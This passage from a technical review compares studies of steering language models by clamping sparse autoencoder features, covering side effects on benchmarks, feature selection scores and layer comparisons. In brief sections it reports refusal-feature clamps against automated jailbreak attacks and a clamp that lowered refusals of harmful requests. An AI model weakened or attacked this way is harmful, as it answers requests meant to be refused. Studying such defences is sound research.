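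Part of the drop in performance on other tasks came from how the researchers chose the feature. They ranked features by how often the model refused harmful requests, which favours a feature that makes it refuse everything. Without steering, the model refused harmful requests 52 points more often than harmless ones. That gap shrank to 28 points with feature 22373 clamped at 12, but grew to 60 with feature 20528. Ranking by the gap would have put feature 20528 ahead.

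The researchers found no refusals among the steered model's benchmark answers, so refusals don't explain the lower scores. Accuracy fell in every MMLU category, including maths. The steered model also chose option C far more often than the others, although the correct answers are spread about evenly over the four letters. Counting how often a model picks each letter is an easy way to detect this kind of damage.

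Clamping the philosophy feature, which isn't a safety feature, also lowered benchmark accuracy, in some cases by more than clamping a safety feature did. It also reduced refusals of harmful requests from about 58% to 34% in the search. When a user asked how to sabotage a neighbour's brakes, the model discussed sabotage as a philosophical concept. But the paper gives Phi-3 benchmark scores for only these three features, all from one SAE at one layer. Testing random vectors of the same length would show whether any change of that size at layer 6 does similar damage.

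### Auto Steer, which chooses its own features

Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire, chooses features and strengths automatically. Given a request such as "be funny", it generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds SAE features that distinguish them, and optimises a value for each feature. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested it with 14 such requests on 171 MMLU questions. A judge model rated behaviour and coherence on scales up to 5.

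| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, no request | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64% |
| Llama-8B, request in the prompt | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66% |
| Llama-8B, Auto Steer | 3.33 | 2.24 | 46% |
| Llama-8B, both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 53% |
| Llama-70B, no request | 3.09 | 4.94 | 86% |
| Llama-70B, request in the prompt | 3.10 | 4.94 | 87% |
| Llama-70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73% |
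| Llama-70B, both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79% |

Auto Steer changed behaviour more than prompting did, but it lowered accuracy by 20 points on the 8B model and 13 on the 70B model. Prompting didn't lower accuracy, but it changed behaviour very little, so the two methods were not compared at equal effect. A prompt that made the answers equally funny might also have lowered accuracy. However, a stronger effect doesn't always mean lower accuracy, since using both methods on the 8B model gave higher behaviour scores and higher accuracy than Auto Steer alone.

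The loss of accuracy depended on the request. On the 8B model with Auto Steer, accuracy was 61% for "concise" but 25% for "educational", no better than guessing. Auto Steer selects different features and values for each request, so this difference could come from the features, their strengths or their number. Sprejer and colleagues tested only the default strength and suggest it may affect the two models differently. The smaller loss on the 70B model is therefore weak evidence that larger models tolerate steering better.

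Some of the lost accuracy may also come from incoherent text. The test counted an answer as wrong if it lacked the required answer tag, which happened mostly in incoherent responses. But coherence is a poor substitute for an accuracy test, because its correlation with correctness was only about 0.3 in both models, or about 9% of the variance.

### Translations that don't stop

A lower score doesn't always mean the model has lost the ability being tested. In *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026) steered two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B by adding the decoder directions of language features. They asked for a translation from English without naming the target language, which the feature was meant to supply. They set the strength to the feature's average activation in the target language minus its average in five other languages,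 so the steering change was about as large as the natural difference.

The steered models wrote in the target language 92% of the time on average, but their translations scored much lower on BLEU than those produced by prompting. BLEU measures the overlap of short word sequences with a reference translation. For German, Llama scored 18.3 with steering and 37.6 with prompting, although nearly all the output was in German either way.

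Zwirner and colleagues explain that the steered models mostly translated correctly but then kept writing. One French translation ended in a long string of "2.2.2.2". The translations may also have been slightly worse. A German sample begins "Auf Montag, Wissenschaftler", a word-for-word rendering of "On Monday, scientists" that isn't correct German. Scoring only the text before the first line break would help separate translation errors from the extra text.

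Steering did better when the model had to read a passage and a question in English and answer in another language. Llama answered in Spanish 80% of the time with steering, 29% with prompting and 95% with both. Of those Spanish answers, 55%, 62% and 67% respectively were correct, though the 62% is based on only 29 answers and could easily be off by 10 points or more. For German, steering alone was hardly better than prompting (38% against 36%), but the two together reached 84%. A language feature may therefore be more useful when steering is combined with prompting than when it is used alone.

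### Which costs grow with strength

The refusal paper also steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at layer 6, with enough clamp values to show how performance on other tasks declines as the clamp gets stronger. These are the results for feature 28305, in percent.

| Clamp | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8 | 3.1 | 68.0 | 78.9 |
| 1 | 67.5 | 5.4 | 66.8 | 83.9 |
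| 2 | 76.5 | 8.5 | 63.4 | 76.6 |
| 2.5 | 80.0 | 11.9 | 59.1 | 60.7 |
| 3 | 82.2 | 16.2 | 53.1 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 84.5 | 25.0 | 40.0 | 0.4 |

Doubling the clamp from 1 to 2 roughly doubled the gain in refusals of harmful requests, from 8 points to 17, but quadrupled the drop in MMLU accuracy, from 1.1 points to 4.6. Doubling it again added only 8 more points of refusals and multiplied the drop in accuracy by six. Similarly, Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that a model's loss on ordinary text grows with the square of the steering strength when steering is weak, although loss and accuracy are different measures. If the harm to other tasks grows faster than the gains, the best setting is often well below the one with the largest effect on behaviour.

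GSM8K accuracy fell much more abruptly, from 61% to 7% between clamps of 2.5 and 3. If the residual length is close to the layer index here too, a clamp of 3 is about half a residual length. The Eiffel Tower feature worked best at roughly the same relative strength at layer 15 of the same model. The features and layers differ, so this doesn't show that the Eiffel Tower clamp ruined arithmetic, but it may have.

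Some of the collapse may be a failure to follow the answer format. Clamping another Llama feature at 4 reduced TruthfulQA accuracy to 0.2%. Random guessing between the two allowed answers, "True" and "False", would score far higher, so the model had probably stopped giving answers that the scoring program could read. Small changes in GSM8K scores also mean little, since a refusal clamp of 1 raised the score by 5 points for no obvious reason.

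The strength needed, and therefore the loss on other tasks, depends on what the clamp is meant to do. Clamping two refusal features in Phi-3 at only 4 cut the success rate of one automated attack from 54% to 13%, while the MMLU score fell by 3 points and the GSM8K score didn't fall. That attack appends tokens optimised against the unsteered model, so optimising them against the steered model might work better. In another attack, a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request. Clamping feature 22373 at 4 lowered this attack's success rate only from 91% to 87%. Lowering it to 10% required a clamp of 12, which caused the large losses described above.

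Some of the loss on other tasks doesn't depend on the clamp value. Even without steering, running Phi-3 on the SAE's reconstruction, which leaves out the reconstruction error, lowered its MMLU score by 2.3 points, far less than the 33 points lost at a clamp of 12. The loss also depends on which prompts are steered. When the researchers steered Phi-3 only on prompts that a classifier marked as unsafe, refusals of harmful requests rose by 28 points, compared with 38 when they steered every prompt, because the classifier missed some unsafe ones. Prompts marked as safe bypassed the SAE, so steering didn't affect performance on them at any clamp value.

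The other two studies can't separate these kinds of side effect. Auto Steer tested only one strength. Zwirner and colleagues tried 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times their usual strength, and found that BLEU fell sharply at the lowest and rose slightly at the highest. But BLEU also falls when the model writes in the wrong language, which happened more often at the lowest strength. The scores therefore don't show whether the extra text after a translation grows with strength or appears whenever the feature is strong enough to switch the language.

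### Predicting side effects before steering

Benchmarking every feature at every strength takes a lot of compute, so it would help to rule out bad features in advance. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict two properties from statistics that require no steering. Stability is how consistently a feature pushes the output logits in the same direction across texts. Spread is the number of features in a later layer's SAE that change noticeably, divided by the size of the change in the logits.

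The statistics include how closely a feature's decoder direction resembles those of other features, how often the feature is active at the same time as others, and how strongly its direction directly affects the logits. Duan fitted a regression to 300 features in each of four models and tested it on features left out of the fit. He then used such predictions to select "clean" and "messy" groups of 25 to 32 features each, and compared the groups on new texts.

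| Model and SAE type | Rank correlation, stability | Rank correlation, spread | Stability, clean and messy | Spread, clean and messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, ReLU | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.61 and 0.54 | 3.49 and 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M, ReLU | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.88 and 0.80 | 0.68 and 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma-2-2B, JumpReLU | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.17 and 0.21 (not significant) | 0.43 and 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TopK | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.22 and 0.21 (not significant) | 0.21 and 0.28 |

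The predictions beat those based only on how often or how strongly a feature activates. But selecting features this way improved both stability and spread only in GPT-2. It improved only stability in Pythia and only spread in Gemma and Llama, reducing spread by 4% and 26% respectively. The most useful statistic also differed between models, so a rule learned on one may not work on another. In Llama, the predictions stayed fairly accurate with an SAE four times as wide, but the benefit of selection became less reliable. The four models also use different types of SAE, so the differences between them could come from the model or the SAE.

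The predictions also concern much weaker steering than a working clamp. Duan added the decoder direction with a coefficient of 1, at the last token only. At layer 16 of Llama, where the residual length is about 16, a decoder vector of length one then has a relative strength of about 0.06. Effects at that strength may not predict what happens at half a residual length. Duan also didn't test whether "clean" features preserve benchmark accuracy. In GPT-2, the only model Duan tested at several strengths, the clean group kept its advantage in stability at a coefficient of 2, but its advantage in spread had weakened.

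## Choosing features that can change the output

A clamp can fail because of the feature rather than the layer. If a researcher clamps one feature at layer 8 and another at layer 22, and only the second changes the output, later layers may be better for steering, but a different feature at layer 8 might also have worked. Researchers usually choose a feature by its label, which describes the text that activates it, so they can easily pick one that has little effect on the output.

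### A score for each role

Arad and colleagues distinguish features that respond to certain words in the input from features that make the model write certain words. They score every feature for both roles, and both scores use a list $\ell$ of the 20 tokens that rank highest when they apply the logit lens to the feature's decoder direction.

For the input score, they take up to 100 passages that strongly activate the feature and record the token in each passage that activates it most. If $T$ is the collection of these tokens, the score is the share of them that are on the list:

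$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplify the feature with a steering factor of 10. They then find the token $\ell^*$ on the list that the model ranks highest as the next token, and combine its rank $r$ with its probability $p$:

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r(\ell^*)}{|V|}\right) p(\ell^*), \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

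Here $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary, about 256,000 tokens for Gemma 2. The rank hardly matters in practice, because even a token in 1,000th place gets a factor of 0.996. The output score is therefore close to the probability that steering gives to the most likely token on the list. Computing the score takes about six seconds per feature on one GPU, or around 27 hours for all 16,000 features of a small SAE.

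The "primary" feature at layer 8 has an input score of 0.822 and an output score of 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues amplified it on the prompt "She saw a", the model wrote about a teacher at medium strength and repeated "school" at high strength. The model behaved as if the previous word had been "primary". The "hair" feature at layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808, and amplifying it moderately produced the readable sentence about a girl with messy hair.

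Features that score high on both measures often make the model produce a word that commonly accompanies the top word on their list. One whose list begins with forms of "contact" made the model write "lenses" repeatedly, and one for "have" produced "been". Arad and colleagues checked this pattern by measuring how often pairs of words occur together in ordinary text. They found that features with high input scores tended to follow it, while those with only a high output score tended to produce the top word itself.

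They count the sentence about a teacher as showing no steering effect, but a judge asked to look for schools would probably have accepted it. A low output score shows that a feature doesn't promote the tokens on its own list, but the feature may still change the output in some other consistent way.

### How the scores change with depth

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, for totals of 2,600 and 4,200 features. In the first half of each model, input scores were typically high and output scores were close to zero, and in the last third this pattern was reversed. Between these regions both scores were low, so the features there neither responded to the words on their lists nor promoted them.

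To test whether the output score predicts steering, they steered with each feature on 50 short openings and counted how often tokens from its list appeared in the next 20 tokens. These tokens appeared an average of 0.5 to 0.6 times per text across all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 times across features with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 still removed about 60% of the features and raised the average by about 0.4 compared with using all features.

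This test is partly circular, because the output score and the count are both based on the same list of tokens. A feature that makes the model write "hair" after one neutral opening will probably do so after 50 others. AxBench gives a more independent test, because its judge checks for the concept in the feature's label without using the list.

### AxBench with and without the filter

AxBench is the best-known evidence that SAE features steer poorly. Wu and colleagues took its concepts from feature labels, mostly written by language models, on Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE features. They then steered toward each concept with the feature it labeled. SAE steering scored 0.165 on average, compared with 0.894 for prompting and 0.615 for LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights.

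They also tried choosing features by detection. For each concept, they picked the feature whose highest activation on a text best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. This raised the average detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The steering score fell slightly, to 0.157.

The table compares these results for Gemma-2-9B with those of Arad and colleagues, who removed features with output scores below various thresholds. ReFT-r1 is a steering vector trained on labelled examples.

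| Method | Layer 20 (48% depth) | Layer 31 (74% depth) |
|---|---|---|
| *Wu and colleagues* | | |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| SAE features | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| *Arad and colleagues* | | |
| SAE features, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

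Which layer is easier to steer depends on the rule used to select features. Layer 31 is ahead by 0.09 without a filter, but layer 20 is ahead by 0.08 with the strictest filter. A researcher who used only one of these rules could therefore reach the wrong conclusion.

Arad and colleagues report a nearly threefold improvement over AxBench's SAE scores, but part of that gain appeared before they filtered out any features. At layer 31, the score rose from 0.140 to 0.387 without a filter and then to 0.470 with the strictest one, so about three quarters of the gain came from something other than the filter. At layer 20, that share was a little under a third. The strictest filter multiplied their own unfiltered score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31.

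The gap before filtering most likely comes from the order of averaging. Arad and colleagues average each rating over five replies and then take the harmonic mean, whereas AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each reply and then averages. Averaging first can never lower the score, and it more than doubled the score of the Eiffel Tower feature. It could also change how the layers rank, because it raises the score most where high concept ratings and high instruction ratings fall on different replies.

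Other differences may contribute to the gap. Arad and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, while Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o mini. Arad and colleagues also took the instructions for most concepts from a different dataset and sampled at a temperature of 0.7 instead of 1. They suggest the instructions and the judge's instability as possible causes, but don't mention the averaging. Rescoring their replies with AxBench's formula would show how much of the gap the averaging explains.

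These differences also make it unsafe to compare the filtered scores with those of AxBench's other methods. The claim that filtered SAE features beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31 is based on scores of 0.470 and 0.401, which were calculated with different formulas. At layer 20, the paper reports that the filtered features reach 90.7% of the best comparable method's score. That percentage matches a comparison with LoRA, which scored 0.602. ReFT-r1 scored 0.630, and a comparison with it would give 87%.

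The filter also changes which concepts count towards the average, because it drops a concept whose feature fails rather than finding a better feature for it. The concepts that remain may be easier for every method, particularly if they are closely tied to a few words. A fair comparison would score prompting, LoRA and ReFT-r1 on the same concepts. It would also report how many features pass each threshold, since the dip from 0.373 to 0.338 at layer 20 suggests that the averages are noisy.

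### Does the output score favour late layers?

The output score favours late layers in at least two ways unrelated to how well a feature steers. The first is through the list of expected tokens. The logit lens skips the remaining layers, so its list becomes a less accurate prediction the more layers remain. For the "primary" feature, later layers turned "the last word was primary" into "the next word is school". This is a sensible use of the feature, but predicting "school" didn't give it a high score.

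The second is dilution, which leaves an early push with a smaller share of the final vector than a late push of the same relative strength. In Llama 3.1 8B, the length of the residual stream is roughly the layer index, so a push of three residual lengths adds a vector of length 9 at layer 3 and 81 at layer 27. The stream is about 32 long at the end. If the layers in between neither amplify nor cancel the push, and it is perpendicular to everything else, its cosine similarity with the final vector is 0.27 when added at layer 3 and 0.93 when added at layer 27. The tokens on the lens list are therefore much more likely to rank highest in the output when the push is late. Gemma 2 has different residual lengths, so the size of this effect there is unknown.

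Still, the output score measures more than depth. When Arad and colleagues repeated the counting test on late layers only, the strictest filter raised the average from about 0.8 to between 1.1 and 1.4. The AxBench comparison also holds the layer fixed, and its score nearly doubled at layer 20. Both results support using the output score to choose between features at one layer.

Neither result supports using the output score to compare layers. Several features that steer well come from depths where a typical output score is near zero, including the Eiffel Tower feature at layer 15 of 32. A fairer score for comparing layers would take the expected words from the feature's concept rather than from the lens. For a feature about primary schools, these words could include "school", "teacher" and "pupil" at any layer.

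### Labels from tagged posts

Jørgensen and Hansen got much better steering on AxBench by changing how they label features. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". For every feature and post, they computed the share of tokens on which the feature was active. If the share was above a threshold $\tau$, they counted this as a prediction that the post had a given tag. They then matched features to tags with a modified F1 score:

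$$F_1^c = \max_\tau \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}\,FP + FN}$$

$TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ count the true positives, false positives and false negatives, and $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag. The constant $\pi_0$ makes scores comparable between common and rare tags by treating every tag as if it appeared on that share of posts. Jørgensen and Hansen set $\pi_0$ to 0.001, so each false positive counts about ten times for a tag on 1% of posts.

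Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball". One feature picks out 60 of them and 20 other posts, and a second picks out 40 of them and only one other post. The ordinary F1 score prefers the first feature, by 0.67 to 0.57. The modified score prefers the second, by 0.53 to 0.33. (The ordinary score may also have worked, since it performed well in a later run that ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts.)

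After matching, they removed features with an output score below 0.001 and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. They clamped each feature on 20 instructions and chose its strength by cross-validation. For several forums, the average steering score was about as high as AxBench's LoRA result, though still below prompting, at both layer 17 and layer 32 of Gemma-2-9B. The layer 17 result is more convincing because they had tuned the method only at layer 32.

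With a feature for alcohol at layer 17, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly. Some zero scores looked like mistakes by the judge. A feature labelled "cavalry" made the model explain that "the horse is ready to eat", and one labelled "ornithology" made it write a biography of Walt Disney as a bird, but the judge gave both replies a concept rating of zero.

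Part of the improvement comes from easier concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels than with those from Neuronpedia, probably because "baseball" is easier to follow than a long automatic description. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's harder concepts, so it would probably rise too if LoRA were trained on the new ones. But easier concepts don't explain all of the improvement, because Jørgensen and Hansen's chosen features still did better than random ones when the judge used the old Neuronpedia labels.

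They also argue that AxBench used a single strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for each concept, so a single strength doesn't explain the gap.

### Why the output score mattered less here

Jørgensen and Hansen found that dropping the output score from the method lowered steering scores only modestly. This seems to contradict Arad and colleagues because the two studies used very different thresholds. Jørgensen and Hansen set theirs at 0.001, where Arad and colleagues also found modest gains, from 0.293 to 0.373 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.415 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues' largest improvement at layer 20 needed a threshold of 0.1, which Jørgensen and Hansen didn't report testing.

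The matching step may also remove many of the features that the output score is meant to catch. The lowest threshold $\tau$ is 0.05, so a feature has to be active on more than 5% of a post's tokens to count. A feature that responds only to the word "primary" would rarely reach that level, while one that stays active throughout a discussion of schools would reach it. On AxBench, Wu and colleagues used a feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, so a single matching word was enough for a feature to score well. This could also explain why choosing features by detection didn't help there.

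Wu and colleagues also had to find a feature for each of 500 fixed concepts, whether or not the SAE had a good one, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches from a large pool of tags. Their result shows that an SAE contains many features that steer well and that researchers can find them with labelled data, but not that they will find one for a given concept.

The method also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs. The clamps may have been too strong, rather than the features or layers being unsuitable. The paper mentions no separate range of strengths for Llama. If the clamps again ran from 100 to 575 and the decoder directions had length one, even the weakest clamp would have been at least three times the length of the residual vector at any layer. The Eiffel Tower feature in the same model worked best at about half the length of the residual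 vector.

### Interpretability and usefulness

The evidence is mixed on whether interpretable features, meaning those whose activations fit a clear description, are also good for steering, though researchers often assume they are. According to Jørgensen and Hansen, a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, found some correlation between interpretability and usefulness for steering, most clearly for JumpReLU SAEs with few active features per token. Arad and colleagues cite earlier work by Paulo and colleagues that found a weak negative correlation between how well a feature's description fits its activations and the feature's causal role.

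Jørgensen and Hansen ran their steering method on SAEs with about 10 active features per token and on less sparse SAEs from the same collection. It worked about equally well on both, so Wu and colleagues' use of SAEs with many active features per token probably wasn't the main reason for AxBench's poor results.

These results may conflict because interpretability can mean several things. The "primary" feature is easy to interpret because it responds to one word, but it doesn't make the model write that word. The features in the tagging study are interpretable in another sense, because they follow the topic of a whole post. Both kinds would score highly if interpretability were measured by how well a description predicts individual activating tokens, but only the second kind has worked well for steering.

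### Discovery scores and steering effects

Researchers also find features by picking those whose activations correlate most strongly with the model's behaviour over many prompts. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* tests whether the strength of this correlation predicts the effect of steering. It covers GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B at one layer each, on tasks such as naming a country's capital or adding two numbers.

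For each feature, the paper measures how far the activation at the last prompt token extends along the feature's decoder direction, and fits a line that predicts the log-probability of the correct answer from this number. The slope of the line, called the coefficient, is the predicted change in log-probability from adding one unit of the direction. The paper then steers by a small amount and measures the actual change per unit. The table shows the results for the ten features with the largest coefficients in each task.

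| Model | Typical size of coefficient, relative to steering effect | Opposite signs, all pairs | Opposite signs where both are significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 130 times | 50% | 6 of 16 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 270 times | 43% | 10 of 27 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 400 times | 21% | 0 of 15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 300 times | 40% | 6 of 22 |

These figures overstate the problem because the coefficients are noisy, being estimated from groups of at most 11 prompts that share a task, an answer and a length. In a simulation where every true coefficient equalled the steering effect, noise alone made the estimates about 33 to 100 times too large and gave nearly half of them the wrong sign. The coefficients estimated from the real data were still about four times larger than noise would explain, and no simulated run matched them. The last column is better evidence about signs. Of the 80 pairs where the coefficient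 and the effect were both clearly different from zero, 22 (28%) had opposite signs.

A coefficient can be misleading even without noise. Suppose two numbers in the activation vector always rise and fall together, but the model's answer depends only on the second. The first number will predict the answer perfectly, so its coefficient will be 1, but changing that number alone won't change the answer. Ordinary prompts can't reveal this, because the two numbers never change separately in them.

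In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Zeroing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Zeroing the 23rd-ranked feature raised that probability from 35% to 40%, although the vector removed was only a quarter as long. This example was chosen after the overall results were known, so it is an illustration and not a typical case.

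### Using gradients to choose features

The same paper offers a better predictor, which is the gradient of the answer's log-probability with respect to the residual stream. The gradient $g$ gives the effect of a very small push in any direction, so the predicted effect of adding one unit of feature $i$ is

$$d_i \cdot g$$

averaged over prompts. One backward pass per prompt gives this number for every feature in the SAE, whereas the output score needs a separate run for each feature. For small pushes, the gradient had the right sign for all 380 pairs of feature and task, and its size was typically within 0.1% of the measured effect.

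Most steering experiments don't use small pushes. When the paper added a vector as long as the feature's maximum activation, the gradient still predicted the right sign for at least 93% of pairs. At five times the maximum, the prediction was off by more than half its own size for 39 to 74% of pairs, depending on the model and how the features were chosen. The Eiffel Tower feature worked best at about 1.6 to 2 times its maximum, so a clamp strong enough to work may be near the limit of what the gradient can predict. The paper also steered only the last token of the prompt, while most clamps apply to every token.

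Gradients still helped choose features. In the paper's 28 comparisons at a strength of one maximum activation, ranking by gradient put the candidate with the largest steering effect first 16 times, while ranking by coefficient did so only once.

The gradient accounts for all the later layers and doesn't depend on the logit lens, so it should underrate early features less than the output score does. It may still underrate them, because models dampen some small changes, and this effect seems stronger when more layers follow the edit. An early feature could therefore have a gradient near zero but a clear effect when steered strongly enough.

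These findings differ from those of the tagging study, where features chosen only by their activations steered well, but the two studies measured different effects. Jørgensen and Hansen tested whether a feature that is active in posts about a topic can make the model write about that topic, while the discovery paper tested whether a feature whose activation follows the probability of a correct answer can change that probability. Many features could be associated with a correct answer without causing it, for instance because they respond to how familiar the question is. Jørgensen and Hansen were surprised that their method worked so well without the output score, since a correlation doesn't guarantee an effect.

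### How many features to try before blaming the layer

A researcher may find no effect at a layer even if the layer contains usable features. If a share $q$ of the candidates can steer the model, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen candidates all fail is $(1-q)^n$.

| Share of candidates that can steer | One fails | Five all fail | Ten all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 80% | 33% | 11% |
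| 10% | 90% | 59% | 35% |

A single failed feature is therefore very weak evidence against a layer. If one candidate in ten can steer ($q = 0.1$), you need to test 29 candidates before the chance that they all fail drops below 5%. Better selection reduces this number by raising $q$, but the selection rule has to be equally good at every layer. A rule based on the output score would raise $q$ more in late layers, making early layers look worse than they are.

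A practical approach is to start with features that match the concept on labelled text, preferring those that stay active through a passage over those that respond to a single word. Gradients can then rank the candidates if the researcher can name words or answers that the clamp should make more likely. The last step is to clamp the top few at several strengths, because no score computed in advance has reliably predicted the result at a working strength.

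## Comparing clamps across layers

To compare layers, a researcher clamps features at several layers and strengths, which gives a grid with one row per layer and one column per strength. Every cell uses the same prompts, judge and sampling settings. The hard parts are deciding which features at different layers count as the same and which cells to compare.

### Building the grid

Relative depth is a better basis than layer index for comparing models, because layer 20 is 77% of the way through Gemma-2-2B but only 48% of the way through Gemma-2-9B. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), which studies how a multiple-choice format affects medical judgements, examines SAE features at about 27%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the depth of two Gemma 3 models. These are layers 9, 17, 22 and 29 in the smaller model and 12, 24, 31 and 41 in the larger one. Measuring at four depths can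 show whether an effect rises, falls or peaks in between, but not exactly where it peaks.

SAEs also differ in quality. The same paper reports a reconstruction error of about 14% for its Gemma SAEs and about 34% for a Qwen3-8B SAE at layer 31. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs at deeper layers of one model usually needed more active features per token to reconstruct equally well. A poor result at a late layer may therefore be due to the SAE and not the layer, so it helps to list the reconstruction error beside each result.

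Each layer has its own SAE, so feature 500 at layer 10 has no connection with feature 500 at layer 20. One way to link them is through the weights. Kaneko and colleagues multiply the encoder matrix of one layer by the decoder matrix of the layer before:

$$M^{(l)} = W_{\text{enc}}^{(l+1)}\, W_{\text{dec}}^{(l)}$$

The entry in row $j$ and column $i$ estimates how much one unit of feature $i$ raises the next encoder's value for feature $j$. One can trace a feature from layer to layer by following the largest entries. In GPT-2 Large, a feature for positive evaluations had a clear successor from layer 14 to layer 17. But a feature for speech split into one for what was said and one for who said it, and a feature for local syntax gradually lost its successor. Kaneko and colleagues trained these features to predict the next layer's features, so ordinary SAEs probably give even fewer clean matches.

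A more practical approach is to match features by concept. The researcher applies the same selection procedure to the same labelled text at every layer and keeps the top five or ten candidate features from each. The results then show how well a concept can be steered from each layer, whether or not the features correspond one to one.

It also helps to distinguish the layer a vector comes from and the layer where the experimenter adds it. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) treats these as separate settings and adds decoder directions from an SAE at one layer to the residual stream at other candidate layers. If the same vector steers the model at layer 15 but not at layer 25, the choice of feature can't explain the difference. However, a direction may mean something else at a layer far from its own, so this test only supplements the grid.

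For the columns, five relative strengths, doubling from 0.1 to 1.6, cover the useful range. They can still miss a working range as narrow as the Eiffel Tower feature's, so a second pass with smaller steps around each layer's best value is worthwhile.

### Choosing a strength on separate prompts

The best score among many strengths partly reflects luck, so comparing best scores can favor layers where more strengths were tested. Suppose every strength at two layers truly succeeds on 30% of prompts, and each is tested on 20 prompts. The measured rates will vary by about 10 percentage points through chance alone. If ten strengths are tested at the first layer and two at the second, the best measured rate will average about 46% at the first and 36% at the second.

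Choosing the strength on separate prompts removes this advantage. In their tests of truthfulness, Kaneko and colleagues used 491 questions to find features, 163 to set the strength and 163 to compute the final score.

The strength with the largest effect isn't always the best one to use. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) found that as strength increased, steering changed more answers up to a point and then fewer. The paper sometimes did not use the coefficient that changed the most answers, because that coefficient did worse in checks for side effects. A study that compares layers should apply the same limit on side effects to each layer.

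Features that never work should also stay in the results. If all ten features at layer 12 work at a relative strength of 0.5, while at layer 24 four work at 0.3 and six never work, averaging only over the features that worked would make layer 24 look easier to steer. Reporting the share of features that failed, along with a median that counts each failure as higher than any tested strength, prevents this.

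### Three fair comparisons

Researchers can compare layers at equal relative strength, at an equal shift in the model's output, or with each layer at its best strength. All three comparisons are fair, but they measure different things and can give different results. The grid below uses invented numbers. Each cell shows the share of replies that bring in the concept and stay coherent, followed in brackets by the output shift, measured as KL divergence in nats per token.

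| Layer | Strength 0.125 | Strength 0.25 | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 15% (0.05) | 30% (0.20) | 15% (0.90) | 0% (3.00) |
| Middle | 2% (0.01) | 10% (0.05) | 45% (0.20) | 15% (0.90) |
| Late | 0% (0.00) | 5% (0.01) | 25% (0.05) | 35% (0.20) |

Each comparison picks a different winner:

| Comparison | Early | Middle | Late | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal relative strength (0.25) | 30% | 10% | 5% | Early |
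| Equal output shift (0.05 nats) | 15% | 10% | 25% | Late |
| Each layer at its best | 30% | 45% | 35% | Middle |

Comparing layers at equal relative strength measures how sensitive the model is to a push of the same proportion at each layer. The model is most sensitive at the middle layer when the strength is 0.5 and at the late layer when it is 1, so a researcher who uses this comparison should show the whole curve of effect against strength.

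Comparing clamps at equal output shift shows how much of the intended effect each one produces for a given change in the model's predictions. Even a shift of 0.05 nats can have a visible effect. If all of it went to one word that the model would otherwise almost never write, that word could make up about 5% of the text. Kaneko and colleagues compared kinds of SAE this way and got the same ranking at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10 nats. They steered every layer at once, so only their procedure applies to comparing layers.

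Someone who wants to steer a model should compare layers using the best strength for each, because they can choose a different strength at each layer. The range of strengths tested has to be wide enough to include each layer's best. In the invented example, the late layer is still improving at the highest strength tested, so its best result could exceed 45%.

### Direct and indirect paths to the output

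If an experimenter adds $\alpha d$ to the residual stream at layer $l$, the vector at the end of the model becomes

$$x'_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{final}} + \alpha d + \sum_{k>l} \Delta_k$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the change that the push causes in the output of layer $k$. The term $\alpha d$ is the direct path. The sum is the indirect path, and it contains every way in which later layers respond to the push. An edit at layer 8 of a 32-layer model has 24 such terms, and an edit at layer 28 has four.

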